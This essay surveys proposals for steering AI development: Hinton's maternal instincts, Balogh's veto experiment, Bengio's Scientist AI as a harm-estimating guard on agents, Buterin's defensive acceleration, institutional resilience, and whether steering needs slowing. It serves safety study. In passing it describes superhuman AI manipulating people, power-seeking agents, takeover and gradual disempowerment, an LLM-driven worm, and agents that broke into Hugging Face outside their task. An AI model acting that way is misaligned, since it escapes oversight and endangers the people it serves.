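Steering means changing what kind of AI people build and how society prepares for it, without relying on slower progress. Amodei gave the idea its best-known slogan in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025): "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He believed that the forces behind AI were too powerful to stop, but that people could still choose the order in which they build things, what they use AI for and how they introduce it. He was most concerned with the order, and wanted researchers to learn to read the inner workings of models before the models became much more powerful.

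In August 2026 Hinton complained that the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that developing AI is like a car's accelerator and regulation is like its brakes. "Regulation is like the steering wheel," he said in Buntz's *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (2026). He still thinks a car needs brakes. In Okic's *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (2026), he says that a car without brakes is in trouble on a hill, and that one without a steering wheel is in "even more trouble".

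If a rule required developers to show that they could monitor their agents before selling them, developers would have a reason to choose designs that are easy to monitor. The same rule would delay the release of other designs.

### AI as a mother

Hinton thinks any attempt to keep superhuman AI submissive will fail, because it could manipulate us as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. A baby can control its mother just by crying because she cares what happens to it. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

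He expects most such AIs to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die. Instrumental convergence would help us here, since an AI that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, just as the paperclip maker has a reason to keep wanting paperclips. But it would protect a slightly wrong kind of care just as firmly. And because a mother devoted to her own child can be ruthless towards other people's children, the AI would also have to care about everyone.

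Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build an AI that cares about people, Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Developers would have to reward real concern, but a grader can see only whether behaviour looks caring. The concern would then have to persist in new situations and through further training.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried to meet some of these requirements in a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. A neural network can bring them water, replace poisoned water, or carry on with its own task, which earns a reward. Balogh proves that a network that learns only from its own reward will behave the same way whatever we count as harm to the people, so concern for them has to come from somewhere else. He adds a separate measure of how acceptable each action is for the person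 affected. The network's reward can't change this measure, which rules out unacceptable actions whenever an acceptable one is available.

A veto works better here than a discount because no reward is large enough to override it. Suppose helping a thirsty person is worth 3 to the network, and a discount multiplies the value of ignoring them by 0.2. The network will still ignore the person if its own task is worth more than 15, because 15 × 0.2 = 3.

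Networks with this protection did no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even after further learning. However, the test world of thirsty people contains only 27 kinds of situation, all known in advance. The veto also restrains a network without making it care about people as a mother would, and Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton is counting on it to do.

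Yann LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun wants AI that can act only to achieve set goals, within hard-wired guardrails. Some of these would be simple, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Others would be empathy and subservience to humans. Engineers can test the knife rule, but nobody knows how to write empathy as a rule of that kind. A system would have to learn it, so LeCun would face the same difficulty as Hinton.

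The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", so her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, makes a related point, building on Stuart Russell's warning that people could become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks they would lose more than their skills, because people learn to care about things by making commitments and taking risks, and an AI that arranged everything would leave them few occasions to do so.

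Good parents prepare their children to live without them, but in Hinton's picture people never catch up with the AI. If the AI made all the important decisions, people would be disempowered, however kind it was. Hinton would presumably accept this in exchange for survival, since he calls AI that parents us "the only good outcome". In the LessWrong discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, one commenter suggests that housecats are the closest example of a creature getting a much cleverer one to look after it. Many cats live very well, but their owners decide whether they go outside or have kittens.

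### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio would rather build AI that has no goals of its own. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original design, which has no lasting goals and can only estimate how probable different answers to a question are. Like a weather model, it makes predictions without preferring any outcome.

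The system's training data would present most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the system learns facts without also learning people's motives. For example, "the earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the earth is flat", which may be true. When asked about the shape of the earth, the system should then estimate what is true rather than imitate what a person would say.

Bengio also wants to keep the system from learning to influence events. Suppose it predicts a petrol shortage, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the petrol runs out. If training rewarded predictions that came true after their release, the system could learn to cause shortages. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule this out by training the system on a fixed set of data, so the effects of releasing a prediction never influence training.

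Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite a safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster needed 20 such errors, and each happened independently one time in ten, all 20 would happen together once in 10²⁰ cases. But if a single blind spot caused all 20, the chance would still be one in ten. The proof therefore relies on dangerous patterns of error being rare and on training not making them more likely. Like the counting arguments about power-seeking, it needs evidence about what real training produces. That evidence will be hard to get until somebody builds the system, and their paper specifies what relabelling the text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

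Customers want agents that do things, but a predictor only answers questions. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that the predictor's first use could be to guard other agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm if the agent went ahead and if it did nothing. Suppose these chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Going ahead multiplies the odds of harm by about ten, which raises the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 2.3. If the limit on this increase is 1, the guard blocks the action.

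A guard like this might have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, since some of the agents recognised that breaking in was outside their task. But it would have helped only if every action had to pass through it. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for those tests.

Bengio also wants to turn the predictor into an agent. It would estimate which action was most likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then take that action. Money and access make most goals easier to achieve, so the agent would again have a reason to seek power. Safety would then depend on whether the safety goal ruled out every harmful way of getting it. Bengio believes he can extend his mathematics to such agents, but LawZero acknowledges that the published argument doesn't cover them. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

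Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, because its training focuses on what is true. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were so, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy keeping up with one another to try a different approach. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might be more willing to take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible.

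LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026), but a version of Scientist AI on the scale of frontier models would cost billions. Without backing from a government or a large company, Scientist AI is therefore unlikely to compete with the leading agents in the next few years. It has a better chance as a guard, because companies already use monitors and would only have to replace them with more trustworthy ones.

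### Building the defences first

Both of these proposals depend on developers building the right kind of AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make the world harder to attack whatever kind of AI they build. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software with mathematically proven security, and better ways to check information. He also wants these defences to work without a central authority in charge.

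Clean air, for example, can help even if nobody solves alignment, because air filters work equally well whether a disease came from nature, a terrorist or an AI. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. Filters that halve the spread bring this down to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows, and 100 cases become almost 5,800 after ten rounds of infection. If rapid testing cuts the spread by another 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others, and the 100 cases shrink to 35 over the same ten rounds.

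Computer security is a harder case. Hinton recently described a new kind of computer worm, developed in research at the University of Toronto, that uses language models. An ordinary worm exploits the same flaw everywhere, so one repair can stop it, but this one looks for a new flaw on each system. If 100 systems each have a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw it can find, there is a 63 per cent chance that it can get into at least one. If defenders used the same models to find and repair flaws first, and cut the chance per system to 0.1 per cent, the chance that it could get into at least one would fall to about 10 per cent.

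The physicist Michael Nielsen is sympathetic to Buterin's idea but, in essays on science and existential risk, has pointed out serious difficulties with it. Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Airlines, for example, have a reason to prevent crashes because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on everybody, as in a pandemic, because no customer gains much by paying to protect the whole world. Somebody else has to fund those defences, and it is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. For example, understanding a virus well enough to make a vaccine may also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

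Nielsen applies this to alignment itself. A chatbot that reliably does what its user wants is safer in one respect, but it is also a better product, so alignment research brings in money for building more powerful systems. A superhuman AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still discover dangerous technologies if the owner wanted them.

Defences would also do little against an AI that gained influence by being useful. Clean air and secure software prevent some violent ways of taking over, but an AI doesn't need those if people willingly put it in charge of their companies.

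### Institutions that can recover

Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that society's ability to withstand shocks matters more than making every AI model safe. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit called STABL to study how institutions should change. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, aligning the leading companies' models won't be enough, because other people will have models without the same safeguards. But a hospital that can keep treating patients without its computers is protected whichever model is used to disable them.

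Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to become faster without giving up the checks that make them useful. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask which parts of drug testing could safely be sped up, perhaps by replacing them with computer simulations. Other people conclude that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, or that little will change.

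They believe there is time for such reforms because AI's effects depend on how fast organisations change. They also argue that capability has limits, citing their own tests of agents on open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is a useful correction to scores on tasks with checkable answers. But METR found that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that agents can be very useful to researchers long before they can write a good paper alone.

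Resilience also can't help people recover from a takeover, even with better hospitals, because recovery requires people who are still in control. But it may be the most relevant of the proposals for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, laws that keep them represented might help them, while a safer AI design would not.

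### Does steering need slowing?

Advocates of slowing AI down say that learning to steer it takes time, and that a race doesn't allow enough. Advocates of steering reply that a pause doesn't by itself produce a safe design. Suppose such a design needs six more years of work at the present rate, and dangerous AI is four years away. A two-year delay would close the gap, as would research that is 50 per cent faster, or a one-year delay combined with research that is 20 per cent faster. If nobody did the research during the delay, the gap would stay the same. And if researchers worked a third more slowly without new models to study, the last two years of work would take three, so the delay would have to be a year longer.

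The disagreement is largely about these unknown numbers. Someone who thinks a safe design is sixty years away has good reason to want a ban with no end date, but may see no need for any delay if they come to think it is two years away.

Several people who want to steer AI also want a way to slow it. Hinton has called for a ban on superintelligence, but according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he also considers more powerful AI inevitable, which is why he proposes giving it maternal instincts. In 2025 Buterin suggested that, if legal liability proved insufficient, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object when the aim becomes keeping things as they are. Their example is resistance to self-driving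 cars that are safer than human drivers.

The people who test whether a model is safe to release would also know when to slow down, so one institution could do both jobs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an American watchdog, funded by the industry, that would screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

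A safe design could also make a treaty easier to agree on. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a technical solution would not be enough, because people could misuse even a safe method. He now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably a greater risk than accidental loss of control. He therefore wants countries to promise never to use advanced AI to dominate others, to share its benefits, and to develop it only with methods that offer strong assurances of safety. The last promise would have little effect until such a method exists.

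The two approaches do compete for people and money. Someone who can inspect a company's training programs for signs of cheating on a speed limit could probably also help build Scientist AI, and few people can do either. A donor who gives LawZero $10 million can't spend it campaigning for a treaty. Political effort is also scarce, and the two sides sometimes want opposite things. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce if a few companies control the best models, whereas Buterin wants defensive tools to be open to everyone. The computer scientist Andrew Ng already suspects that leading companies talk about extinction to get laws against freely available models. A campaign for strict limits could turn people like him against safety measures they might otherwise support.

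Progress in steering AI can also weaken the case for slowing development, because developers who think the danger is small have little reason to slow down. A design that cuts the risk from 10 to 2 per cent makes the world much safer even if everyone then races, but developers who wrongly believe they have such a design will race with the risk still at 10 per cent.

Bengio's most urgent request is that AI companies not let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. This would change how companies build AI, so it counts as steering. But a company that did this would probably also slow down, and it would want to know that its rivals were doing the same.
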